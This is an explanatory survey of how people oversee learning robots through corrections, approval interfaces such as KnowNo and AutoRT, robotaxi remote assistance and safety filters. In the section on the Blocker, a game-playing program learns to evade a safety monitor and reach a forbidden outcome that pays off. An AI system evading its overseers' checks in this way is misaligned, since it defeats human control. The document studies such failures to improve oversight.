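Xu and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that corrections can keep helping after ordinary demonstrations stop helping. When they trained clothes-folding policies on increasing amounts of expert data, the success rate rose from 34% with 30 hours to 84% with 120 hours, but was 82% with 160 hours. In a separate experiment, three rounds of corrections raised a policy's success rate from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%.

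The plateau has been attributed to situations that the policy gets into but experts don't, which more expert demonstrations cannot cover. This is consistent with the 2010 racing game experiment, where extra expert laps didn't help either.

The two experiments are not a fair comparison of an hour of demonstrations with an hour of corrections, because the policy that received corrections had already trained on 18,695 expert trajectories covering ten sub-tasks and so differed from the policies in the first experiment. Xu and colleagues did not run a more direct test, such as giving the 84% policy 40 hours of corrections instead of 40 more hours of demonstrations. Ye and colleagues also interpret the results as support for targeted corrections rather than as a general scaling law. Still, the final 93% is well above the best result from demonstrations alone, and a developer whose results have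 levelled off has good reason to try corrections next.

Human demonstrations are still needed to train the initial policies that people then correct. *Pixel-UMI* reports 73.41% average progress when the final training set contained only corrected robot attempts, but people had collected those attempts by correcting policies first trained on human demonstrations. Without such a policy, successful robot demonstrations of these tasks would often have been hard to collect.

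### Sharing control throughout

With takeovers, the robot has to get into trouble before a person can correct it. Rare failures may take many attempts to appear, and some damage, such as a smashed plate, cannot be undone. Once the person takes over, the robot quickly returns to situations typical of expert control, so only the first few moments of the recording show the person correcting the policy's mistake.

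Some methods blur the boundary between human and robot control. With CR-DAgger, the person adds small corrections to the policy's movements without fully interrupting it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Data Inoculation*, reversed the arrangement in October 2026. The person operates the robot for the whole attempt, and a learned policy adds small disturbances to their commands. If *a* is the person's command, the robot executes

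ã = a + αΔ

where Δ is the policy's disturbance, with each component between −1 and 1, and α caps its size. The person sees the arm drift and corrects it with their next commands. The recording therefore contains small errors together with the recoveries from them, and the person never has to hand over control.

Li and colleagues generate errors with a disturbing policy trained to help the person succeed. Early in training, the policy has not yet learned to help, so its attempts push the arm into bad positions. Li and colleagues also expect its mistakes to resemble those of the final policy, since both learn from the same data with a similar objective. As the disturbing policy improves, its disturbances shrink and some become useful. Operators using the method started with a lower success rate than those using plain teleoperation, caught up about a quarter of the way through collection, and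 finished with a higher rate.

Three operators collected data for three precise tasks on a physical arm. The arm had to pick up two cubes together and balance them on a third, thread a USB-C cable through a hole barely wider than the plug, and remove the Q key from a keyboard with a small tool. Li and colleagues compared their method with plain teleoperation and random disturbances. They trained policies on each dataset by behaviour cloning and by offline RL, which learns from recorded attempts without further practice.

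| Task | Training | Plain teleoperation | Random disturbances | Data Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | Behaviour cloning | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Cable | Offline RL | 35% | 56% | 67% |
| Cubes | Behaviour cloning | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Cubes | Offline RL | 42% | 42% | 59% |
| Key | Behaviour cloning | 63% | 69% | 72% |
| Key | Offline RL | 81% | 67% | 84% |

The figures are averages over nine separate rounds of data collection for the cubes and five for each of the other tasks, with 20 trials per trained policy. The cable result is the most convincing. With behaviour cloning, the five policies trained on plain teleoperation succeeded between 4 and 11 times out of 20, and those trained with Data Inoculation between 12 and 16 times. On the keyboard task, Data Inoculation's advantage over plain teleoperation is small enough to be due to chance.

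The learned disturbances also seem to produce corrections where they are most useful. In the cube task, the operator made most corrections while placing and releasing the cubes, when nearly all failures happen. With random disturbances, the operator made many of them after the release, as the arm moved away.

Li and colleagues did not compare Data Inoculation with takeovers, so it is unclear which gives better data for the same amount of human time. Their method needs an operator throughout collection, while a supervisor of a mostly competent robot may step in only now and then. Keeping the person in charge also has limits. The robot carries out each command after a fixed delay, similar to the lag that worried Kelly and colleagues, and operators in early experiments struggled to respond when the disturbances changed direction too often. Li and colleagues addressed this by holding each disturbance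 steady for half a second.

### Judgements instead of actions

People can often tell that a robot did something badly even if they couldn't control it well enough to do better. They can rate an attempt, approve or reject an action, or pick the better of two attempts. A common way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability

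P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

R is a learned reward. If R is one point higher for A than for the alternative, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts R until the predictions fit the choices people made, and RL can then train the policy to increase R.

People can give this feedback without operating the robot, even afterwards from recordings. But the robot has to make the attempts first, including bad ones, and using the reward usually takes more trial and error.

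Robots can also learn very different things from different kinds of feedback. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, studied robots that can already do their job but don't know which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. The robot could request a correction, a demonstration, a ranking of two actions or approval of an action, and in some tests it could use records of where people looked. In some feedback formats, the person could also mark a side effect as mild or severe.

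The method first groups similar situations and asks more questions about the groups where recent answers differed most from the robot's predictions. It then picks a feedback format based on how informative that format has been, how much effort it takes, and how likely the person is to respond, with a bonus for formats it has rarely tried. The robot trains a model of side effects on the answers and plans a new route that balances avoiding predicted harm against completing the task efficiently.

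In four simulated settings, this approach produced side-effect penalties similar to or lower than those of the alternatives. Among single formats, corrections needed the fewest queries but required constant human guidance. Approval needed many more queries, and rankings did less to prevent side effects unless the robot combined them with corrections. Collecting demonstrations before corrections helped in a box-pushing task, but the reverse order worked better in the vase task, which supports choosing the format as learning proceeds.

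Caution made the robot slower. In the vase task, its average cost of reaching the goal was 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and about 54 for one that knew the true penalties from the start. Learning from rankings can also be unsafe, because the better of two actions may still be unacceptable. When both options were dangerous, the simulated person picked one at random and the robot recorded it as acceptable.

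These experiments are weak evidence about real people. Anand and Saisubramanian generated most of the feedback by computer, apart from recorded human play and gaze for an Atari game, and they assumed that feedback is immediate and accurate.

RLIF, a 2024 method by Luo and colleagues, uses a person's decision to intervene as a reward signal, treating each intervention as a sign that the policy has failed. RL then trains the policy to make interventions less likely. The person's corrective actions don't have to be good, because the robot learns from the fact that they stepped in, so it can end up performing better than its supervisor. HG-DAgger, by contrast, trains the policy to imitate the corrections, including clumsy ones. But RLIF depends on the person noticing mistakes, because the policy isn't penalised for failures they miss.

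### Late and inconsistent interventions

All of these methods have trouble if people intervene at the wrong moment. In their August 2026 paper on GAINS, an RL method designed for unreliable interventions, Zhang and colleagues measured how consistently people time their interventions. They collected 100 videos of a VLA failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

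If a person intervenes 3.3 seconds after a mistake, a robot that acts 10 times a second has taken 33 actions in the meantime. RLIF then penalises an action long after the one that caused the problem, and may penalise a different one next time. Late corrections also affect imitation, because they start from a worse position and the recording before them contains more bad actions.

GAINS estimates the range of outcomes that might follow an action, while most RL methods estimate only the average. During practice, it compares actions by the lower part of that range. The robot receives 10 points for completing the task and loses 1 point just before an intervention. Suppose one action reliably leads to a total of 5 points, while another leads to 10 points 60% of the time and −1 point 40% of the time. The second has the higher average, at 5.6, but it averages only about 3.7 over the worst 70% of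 its outcomes, so the robot picks the first.

GAINS reached over 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes of training on two physical tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. Zhang and colleagues think RLIF did poorly on the USB task because people could not see the plug well and intervened late. In simulation, GAINS reached 94% success on a box-arranging task, which they report as an improvement of 44% over RLIF and 75% over Sirius. It also beat HIL-SERL, an RL system that learns from human corrections. When they removed GAINS's cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and the robot committed an average of 28 more safety violations during training.

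The simulated results need careful interpretation. People chose when to intervene, but trained policies supplied the corrective actions. GAINS clearly beat the other methods on only two of the four tasks, and Zhang and colleagues had used GAINS to train the correcting policies for those two. They also did not vary how late the interventions were, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from handling bad timing rather than from better RL in general. On the physical tasks, people supplied the corrections, so the first problem does not arise.

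These results suggest that interventions can still be useful training data when their timing is inconsistent. But a learning method that tolerates inconsistent timing does not make people react sooner. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels about 80 centimetres in 3.3 seconds, far enough to knock a glass off the table or hit somebody standing beside it.

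## Interfaces that reduce robot decisions to a few checked options

A structured decision interface reduces a robot's open-ended choice to a few defined options, which a person or a rule-following model can select or refuse. A supervisor who reacts 3.3 seconds late can't stop a moving arm in time, but may have plenty of time to answer a question if the robot waits.

A person can approve or reject a proposal such as "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" before the robot moves, but nobody can check all 420 numbers that the two-armed station used by Allshire and colleagues receives each second, or say which one was the mistake. The record of each approval or rejection is also short, containing only the question, the options, the model's score for each option and the answer. A developer can use these records to count how often the model preferred a wrong option, find out who approved it, and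 reuse every answer as a labelled example.

The interface checks only the decision, not its execution, so an arm can still crush a bowl while carrying out an approved action. The options may also mention an object that isn't there or leave out the only sensible action, and the person may pick the wrong option.

### KnowNo

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo for this kind of ambiguity. It works in four steps:

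1. A language model receives a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples, and proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The program asks the model which option is right and reads off the probability that the model gives each letter.
3. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses from the remaining options, or stops the robot if the right one isn't among them. If the right answer is E, the person supplies the missing action.

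A language model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the result depends heavily on the sentence's length. Labeling each option with a single letter avoids this problem because the model can compare the probabilities of the letters instead of whole sentences.

The threshold is harder to choose, because language models can be very confident in wrong answers. KnowNo sets it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of calibration scenes for which people have already marked the right option. Let N be the number of these scenes and f_i the probability that the model gave to the right option in scene *i*. Each scene gets a score

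κ_i = 1 − f_i

which is high when the model did badly. A new scene also has such a score, but nobody knows it yet, because nobody has marked the right option. If the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes and all are independent, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 scores. The chance that it is no higher than the k-th lowest calibration score is therefore at least k/(N + 1). To make this chance at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate that the user accepts, KnowNo takes

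k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call the k-th lowest calibration score q. If the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, the right option will be among them in at least a share 1 − ε of new scenes. The argument never assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate.

In an invented example, the table-clearing robot's model gave the correct option these probabilities in nine calibration scenes: 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.31 and 0.12. The user accepts an error rate of 20%, so k = 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, so the probability threshold is 0.31. The robot then receives the instruction "put the cup away" at a table with a glass and a paper cup.

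| Option | Probability | Reaches 0.31? |
|---|---|---|
| A: put the glass in the rack | 0.48 | Yes |
| B: put the paper cup in the bin | 0.35 | Yes |
| C: put the paper cup in the rack | 0.09 | No |
| D: stack the two cups | 0.05 | No |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.03 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks. If A had scored 0.82 and B 0.13, the robot would have put the glass in the rack without asking. For a user who accepts an error rate of at most 10%, k is 9 and the threshold is 0.12, so the robot would ask with either set of scores.

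Nine scenes are too few for an error rate of 5%, because k would be 10 and there is no tenth score. A developer has to label at least 1/ε − 1 scenes, which is 19 for an error rate of 5%, 999 for one in a thousand, and 99,999 for one in 100,000. This difficulty, which test driving shares, makes the method better suited to everyday mistakes than to rare disasters.

An unlucky draw of calibration scenes can also make the threshold too lax. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 scenes and a stricter setting, which gives 99% confidence that the target holds for the particular scenes they drew. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%.

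Plans with several steps need another adjustment because each choice affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. Even if they were, ten steps that are each right 95% of the time would all be right only about 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues treat a whole plan as one calibration example and score it by the step where the model gave the right option the lowest probability. The robot applies the resulting threshold at every step, and the guarantee then covers the complete plan.

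### How often KnowNo asks

In simulation, an arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions, such as "a few blocks" or "next to the green bowl". Over 200 trials for each method and type of ambiguity, KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target. The most direct comparison is with Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their total probability exceeds the target. KnowNo needed up to 24% less human help than Simple Set at some success levels.

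Ren and colleagues then ran two experiments on physical robots. In the first, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which were given to the language model. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects, put them in a drawer or sorted them into bins. To compare fairly how much help each method needs, they tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation.

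| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0 |

Asking for help is clearly useful, but in the food task KnowNo asked for it at least once in 92% of trials. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions would presumably ask less often. A weaker language model leads to more requests. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, planning still met the target, but the help rate rose to 86%.

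The kitchen robot had a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. The gap comes from failures that the interface doesn't check for, because its guarantee assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out any option it chooses.

The 85% success target is also an average over all decisions, including the ones a person makes, so it does not measure how reliable the robot is when it acts alone. In the kitchen, the robot acted without help in 33% of trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong. In the worst case, if every wrong plan fell among the unassisted trials, about 39% of the robot's independent decisions would have been wrong, though the true share is probably lower.

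### Calibration needs local data

The ranking argument fails if the calibration scenes don't resemble deployment. Suppose the table-clearing robot moves to a restaurant with unfamiliar dishes, where the model typically gives the right option a probability of only 0.2. The old threshold of 0.31 then removes the right option in most scenes. If the only option scoring above 0.31 is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking. So a robot needs data from the place where it will work before its requests for help are reliable there.

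Calibration requires much less data than training. Labelling 400 scenes took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for plans with several steps. Ren and colleagues envisage a robot that collects its calibration set in the user's home by asking the user what they meant. The robot would need help with everything during that period, but it wouldn't have to make mistakes to get the data. Knowing when to recalibrate is harder, since homes and the people in them change.

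Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) extended the method to teams of robots in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*. Treating a team as one large robot multiplies the options, so five robots with ten possible actions each have 100,000 joint choices. Wang and colleagues let the robots choose in turn, which reduces this to 50 scores per round and shows the supervisor which robot is unsure. An unsure robot can have the team choose again in a different order, and it asks a person only if that fails. They also point to a robust form of conformal prediction that remains valid when deployment differs slightly from calibration. It covers only limited differences, so someone still has to judge how much the restaurant differs from the calibration setting.

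KnowNo's options are sentences, and Ren and colleagues named uncertainty in the robot's perception and movements as the next thing to include. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) moves in that direction by using candidate actions sampled from the robot's own policy as the options. The system predicts each action's outcome and describes that outcome in words, and a vision-language model judges the descriptions. Conformal prediction is then used to select which candidates to keep, with a conservative score that penalises the model for leaving out any suitable option. This brings the check closer to what the arm will do, but the check also depends on the predicted outcomes.

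Related systems apply the idea to other kinds of robot. *CPNav* (2026) calibrates the individual movements of a robot searching for an object, whereas earlier navigation methods mostly calibrated the decision to stop. It is meant for environments the robot has never seen, where it is hardest to tell whether the calibration scenes are representative. *ENCP* (2026) adapts conformal prediction to robots that navigate by verbal instructions, and *INSIGHT* (2025) generates a VLA's requests for help while the model runs.

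### AutoRT

In KnowNo, a person gives the robot its instructions. This becomes a bottleneck in data collection, because someone has to think of thousands of varied tasks that are possible and safe in the room where the robot is. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate these tasks for a fleet of one-armed mobile robots in Google's offices, kitchens and cafeterias.

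Each robot drives to a spot where it is likely to find objects. A vision-language model then describes the scene and lists five objects, such as a sponge, a napkin and a snack. A language model proposes tasks involving these objects. In a second prompt, a language model receives the tasks and a summary of the available collection methods, and it either assigns each task to a method or rejects it with a reason. The program picks one of the accepted tasks at random, the robot attempts it, and the cycle starts again.

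The robot had three control methods. A scripted policy could only pick things up. RT-2, a vision-language-action model, could also move objects, knock them over, stand them upright and open or close things. For everything else, a person teleoperated the robot.

Both the proposals and the filter follow a written "robot constitution". Its foundational rules adapt Isaac Asimov's 1942 laws of robotics. The first forbids injuring a human. Ahn and colleagues dropped Asimov's clause about allowing harm through inaction, because their robots can't do much about most harms and they didn't want to bias the robots towards inaction. They also put self-protection above obedience, because they thought the robots needed protection from people's requests more than people needed protection from the robots. Safety rules exclude tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical devices. Embodiment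 rules describe the robot's limits, such as having only one arm and being unable to lift anything heavier than a book. A last rule passes on any instruction from the user, such as a request to collect gardening tasks.

These rules are specific enough that people can check the reason for each refusal. When a prompt designed to elicit unsafe tasks produced the task of cutting paper with scissors, a filter without the constitution assigned it to a teleoperator, while the filter with the constitution rejected it under the rule on sharp objects.

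### What AutoRT collected

Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings collected about 77,000 episodes with more than 6,650 different instructions. At peak, more than 20 robots ran at once. One person supervised three to five mobile robots or up to eight stationary ones. The program limited teleoperation according to how many robots each person supervised, so a person with three robots would teleoperate in fewer than a third of episodes.

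| Collection method | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking | 73,293 | 21% |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

The reported total therefore consists mostly of attempts to pick something up, and about four in five of these failed. Teleoperation supplied 4% of the episodes and about 14% of the successes. RT-2 did badly because the surroundings differed a lot from its training data. Ahn and colleagues therefore ran it less often, leaving nearly all the work to people and a simple script.

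The language models improved the task list. In a test with 75 proposals per method, 83% of the model's tasks were feasible, compared with 52% for random pairings of verbs and objects, which produced tasks like "open keyboard". When the user gave an instruction, the share of tasks relevant to it rose from 28% to 61%, though feasibility fell slightly to 77%.

Ahn and colleagues checked the filter on 259 tasks from 64 scenes. They judged 31 of these unsuitable, and the filter caught 17. It also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, which matters little when new proposals are easy to generate. The 14 unsuitable tasks it missed all came from the prompt for complex and creative teleoperation tasks. They did no damage because the teleoperators rejected every one, but missing nearly half of the unsuitable tasks would be much more worrying without a person at the controls.

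They also tested the system in five scenes that contained people, sharp objects or lifelike toy animals. The table shows how many of the tasks that remained after filtering were safe.

| Prompt that proposed the tasks | No filter | Filter without rules | Filter with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 | 11 of 43 | 13 of 15 |
| Contained no rules | 9 of 50 | 5 of 34 | 8 of 14 |
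| Contained the constitution | 35 of 50 | 26 of 39 | 25 of 30 |

A second check by a language model was almost useless without the rules in the constitution. The rules helped at both stages, but using them twice still left 5 unsafe tasks out of 30. The filter with the constitution caught 34 of 36 unsafe tasks when the first prompt had asked for unsafe tasks, but only 10 of 15 when the first prompt already contained the constitution. Two checks of this kind are far from independent, probably because the first removes the blatant violations and the same model with the same rules tends to miss the rest again.

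Ahn and colleagues combined the constitution with other safeguards. The robots stopped when the force on a joint passed a limit, and each had an emergency stop button. Staff removed hazardous objects from the rooms in advance. Somebody had to keep every robot in sight unless a barrier enclosed the workspace. The seven months of operation are thus evidence about the constitution, these safeguards and human supervision combined.

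The data improved an existing policy a little. RT-1, an earlier Google robot model, had failed all 24 attempts at picking objects up from unfamiliar heights. After further training on an equal mix of its original data and AutoRT's, it succeeded in three of 24. On wiping tasks, it went from one success in ten to three. With only the teleoperated part of AutoRT's data, it succeeded in none of the 24 picks and two of the ten wipes, so the autonomous attempts may have helped. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Ahn and colleagues describe the comparison as a sanity check. They also suspect that the data's variety makes it hard to learn from, because each task appears only a few times.

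*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) addresses the weakest part of this design: a few researchers wrote one set of rules by hand and tested it in five difficult scenes. The paper generates constitutions, including amended versions, and scores them on a benchmark under normal and adversarial conditions. A developer can then choose rules by measured performance, at least for the robot's judgement.

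### Remote assistance for robotaxis

The largest deployments of such interfaces are on public roads. When a driverless Waymo car reaches a construction site with oddly arranged cones, it may ask a staff member to confirm which lane the cones close. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the car and staff communicate mainly through such questions and answers. Staff can view and rewind the car's camera feeds and see a 3D model of what the car has detected. In the hardest cases, they can propose a path, which the car evaluates before using it. The car keeps driving itself throughout and may resolve the question before anyone replies.

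In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American operators for details. Aurora replied that its staff can only advise its driverless trucks and cannot steer or brake them (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). If nobody answers a truck's request, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's staff suggest driving choices, or approve the vehicle's own proposals when these go beyond its pre-approved behaviour. Tesla is an exception because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*).

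According to Waymo's letter to the senator, staff don't watch particular cars. Each request goes to an available person certified for that type of question. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the person then returns to a common pool. The system logs every interaction, and anyone who makes a mistake immediately loses their certificate until they have retrained. Specially trained staff can also use a tool to move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though nobody had used it outside training.

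Breaking the task into questions lets a small staff serve many cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 people on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is one person for about 43 vehicles, compared with one for three to five of AutoRT's mobile robots, though AutoRT's supervisors had to watch their robots and sometimes operate them. Seventy people around the clock work about 700,000 minutes a week, so they could have given the cars at most 1.8 minutes of help per ride. The fleet has since become busier. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September.

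All seven companies declined to tell the senator how often staff help their cars. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret. It says that the rate of requests per mile has fallen and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before staff answer. Both claims are plausible, but outsiders can't check them. *Physical AI* defines a robot's autonomy by how much it depends on human assistance, so nobody outside these companies knows how autonomous the cars are by that definition.

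In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman also questions the line between advice and driving. Waymo says its vehicle is always "in charge" of the driving task, but Koopman points out that this doesn't rule out a person doing part of it. The objection is weak when a person only answers a question about cones, but stronger when they draw the path the car follows.

### When the answer is wrong

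On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Someone in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers illegally passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody was hurt.

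The short record in this case let investigators establish the car's question, the answer and where the answer came from, which would be much harder to extract from a stream of steering commands. The case also shows the risk of reducing a scene to one word, since a single wrong answer was enough to undo the car's correct decision to stop.

Operators say their cars reject unsafe advice, and Markey's office argues that this incident casts doubt on the claim. The protection probably works better for some advice than for others. If a person proposes a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait, as one of Waymo's cars does in a video the company published. But when a car asks whether a bus has its signals on, its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has little basis for overruling the answer. KnowNo's guarantee has the same gap because it assumes the person always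 answers correctly. For questions where a wrong "no" could kill a child, an operator could require two people to agree before the car moves, though the car would wait longer.

Many requests can also arrive at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day. The cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to the congestion. A staffing level that works when cars need help independently can fail when one event affects hundreds of them. Stopping to wait for an answer is usually the safe choice for one car, but it can block a street when many cars do it.

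Sometimes no answer an operator can give is enough. After a mass shooting in Austin about two months later, a confused Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way.

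## Safety filters and recovery policies during learning

A robot learning a task by trial and error chooses several actions a second, and it must try some unusual ones to find better ones. A person cannot approve each action in advance, so developers use a safety filter, which checks every proposed action and blocks or replaces those it predicts to be unsafe. The replacement can come from a recovery policy, a separate policy that takes over near a predicted failure and steers the robot back to safe states.

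A good safety filter lets a robot collect data on real hardware before its own policy is safe, but filters that learn to predict danger usually need examples of dangerous situations first.

### A limit on risk

Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Constrained RL adds a limit on danger. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, write the problem as

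maximise R(π) subject to Q_risk(s₀, a₀) ≤ ε

R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action, and ε is the highest risk the developer accepts. The risk is

Q_risk(s_t, a_t) = E[c_t + γc_{t+1} + γ²c_{t+2} + …]

where c is 1 in a state that violates a constraint, such as a broken plate, and 0 otherwise. An attempt ends at its first violation, so with γ = 1 the risk is exactly the probability that a violation will happen. With a smaller γ, later violations count for less. At γ = 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen in 20 steps adds only 0.12 to the risk, so a robot with a limit of 0.2 would carry on towards it for a while.

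The limit describes the policy that training should end with, and by itself it does not stop the robot from breaking plates during training.

### Why penalties are not enough

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λC(s)

C(s) is 1 if the state violates a constraint, and λ is the size of the penalty. Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training, raising it while the predicted risk exceeds the limit. In either case, a robot that starts without knowledge of the danger has to break some plates before it learns to avoid breaking them. λ is also hard to choose. If it is too small, the robot can still earn more reward by working carelessly, and if it is too large, the robot may avoid the plates altogether. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that methods of this kind were relatively sensitive to λ.

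Even a very large penalty may not stop violations permanently. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Trial without Error* on Atari games, where they defined certain outcomes as catastrophic. In Pong, they prohibited the program from moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The penalty was larger than anything the program could win in an episode, so breaking the rule was never worthwhile, but the program never completely stopped breaking it.

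Saunders and colleagues attribute the program's continued attempts at forbidden moves to catastrophic forgetting. Once the program avoids the bottom of the screen, its recent experience contains no penalties, and further training overwrites what it learned from earlier penalties. In a program that had mastered Pong, the probability of a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers switched learning off, attempts fell from about 12 per 1,000 episodes to 3, and when they also made the program always choose its most likely action, attempts fell to zero. A robot that keeps learning on the job therefore needs a check that stays in place after it seems to have learned the rule.

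### A person who blocks actions

Saunders and colleagues had a person supervise a program as it learned to play a game. For about the first four and a half hours, the game ran slowly while the person watched every frame, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones, and penalized the program for proposing them. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and set its threshold to err on the side of blocking too much. The Blocker replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

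It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and in Space Invaders, where the program was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers. In Pong, it also worked on other learning programs, including one that Saunders and colleagues had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but a well-timed death let the program repeat that level, which earned more points than moving on to the second. The Blocker stopped the usual ways of dying, but after 16 million frames the program discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, where the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. When a forbidden outcome earns more reward, a program learning by trial and error also finds the filter's mistakes. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained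 the Blocker, which cut deaths from 20 per 10,000 frames to one. Without any oversight, the rate was 50.

The human labour was modest only because the program misbehaved so often. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such a program would take 110 days of nonstop watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with ledges in many different rooms, they estimated at least a year.

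This is awkward for robotics, where developers now usually start RL with a policy that already works fairly well. A safer initial policy makes the supervisor wait longer for each example of danger. The games also ran slowly enough for a person to react, and a last-moment move could always avert the catastrophe. When a plate begins to slide off a robot's tray, a person can't react in time, and a last-moment move may not save it.

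### Limits that engineers specify

If engineers can write a danger down as a formula, nobody has to demonstrate it. The survey of contact-rich tasks by Zhang and colleagues describes force envelopes, which limit how large a force can be, how fast it can rise and how much can build up over a contact, with stricter limits near fragile surfaces. Impedance control helps a robot stay within these limits by making the arm behave like a spring. If the stiffness is 500 newtons per metre and the policy mistakenly aims 1 centimetre below a table's surface, the arm settles at a force of about 5 newtons.

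Control barrier functions do something similar for positions. An engineer defines a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to a glass. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, use a typical filter of this type. If the policy proposes action *a*, the filter finds the action ã that minimises

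½‖ã − a‖² subject to ḣ(x, ã) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, the filter changes the action as little as possible while making the robot slow down as it nears the boundary. Suppose h is the distance to the glass and α(h) = 2h, in metres and seconds. At 10 centimetres, the arm may approach at up to 20 centimetres a second. At 1 centimetre, the limit is 2 centimetres a second, and at the boundary it is zero. The arm can still move sideways or away as fast as it likes.

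*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most filters intervene only when a safety margin reaches a threshold. The safety guarantee holds if the filter has an accurate model of how actions move the robot and accurate locations for the objects it must avoid, such as a glass. Forces are harder to handle than distances because they change abruptly on contact.

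### Learning to predict danger

When engineers can't write the danger down, the robot can learn a safety critic, a function that estimates Q_risk from data. Recovery RL combines a critic with two policies, one that only maximises reward and one that only minimises risk:

1. Before practice begins, train the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations.
2. At each step, let the task policy propose an action.
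3. If the estimated risk is at most ε, carry out the action. Otherwise, carry out an action from the recovery policy.
4. Update both policies and the critic with the result.

When the recovery policy steps in, the system records the result as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. The task policy can then learn that this action leads to a detour. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task.

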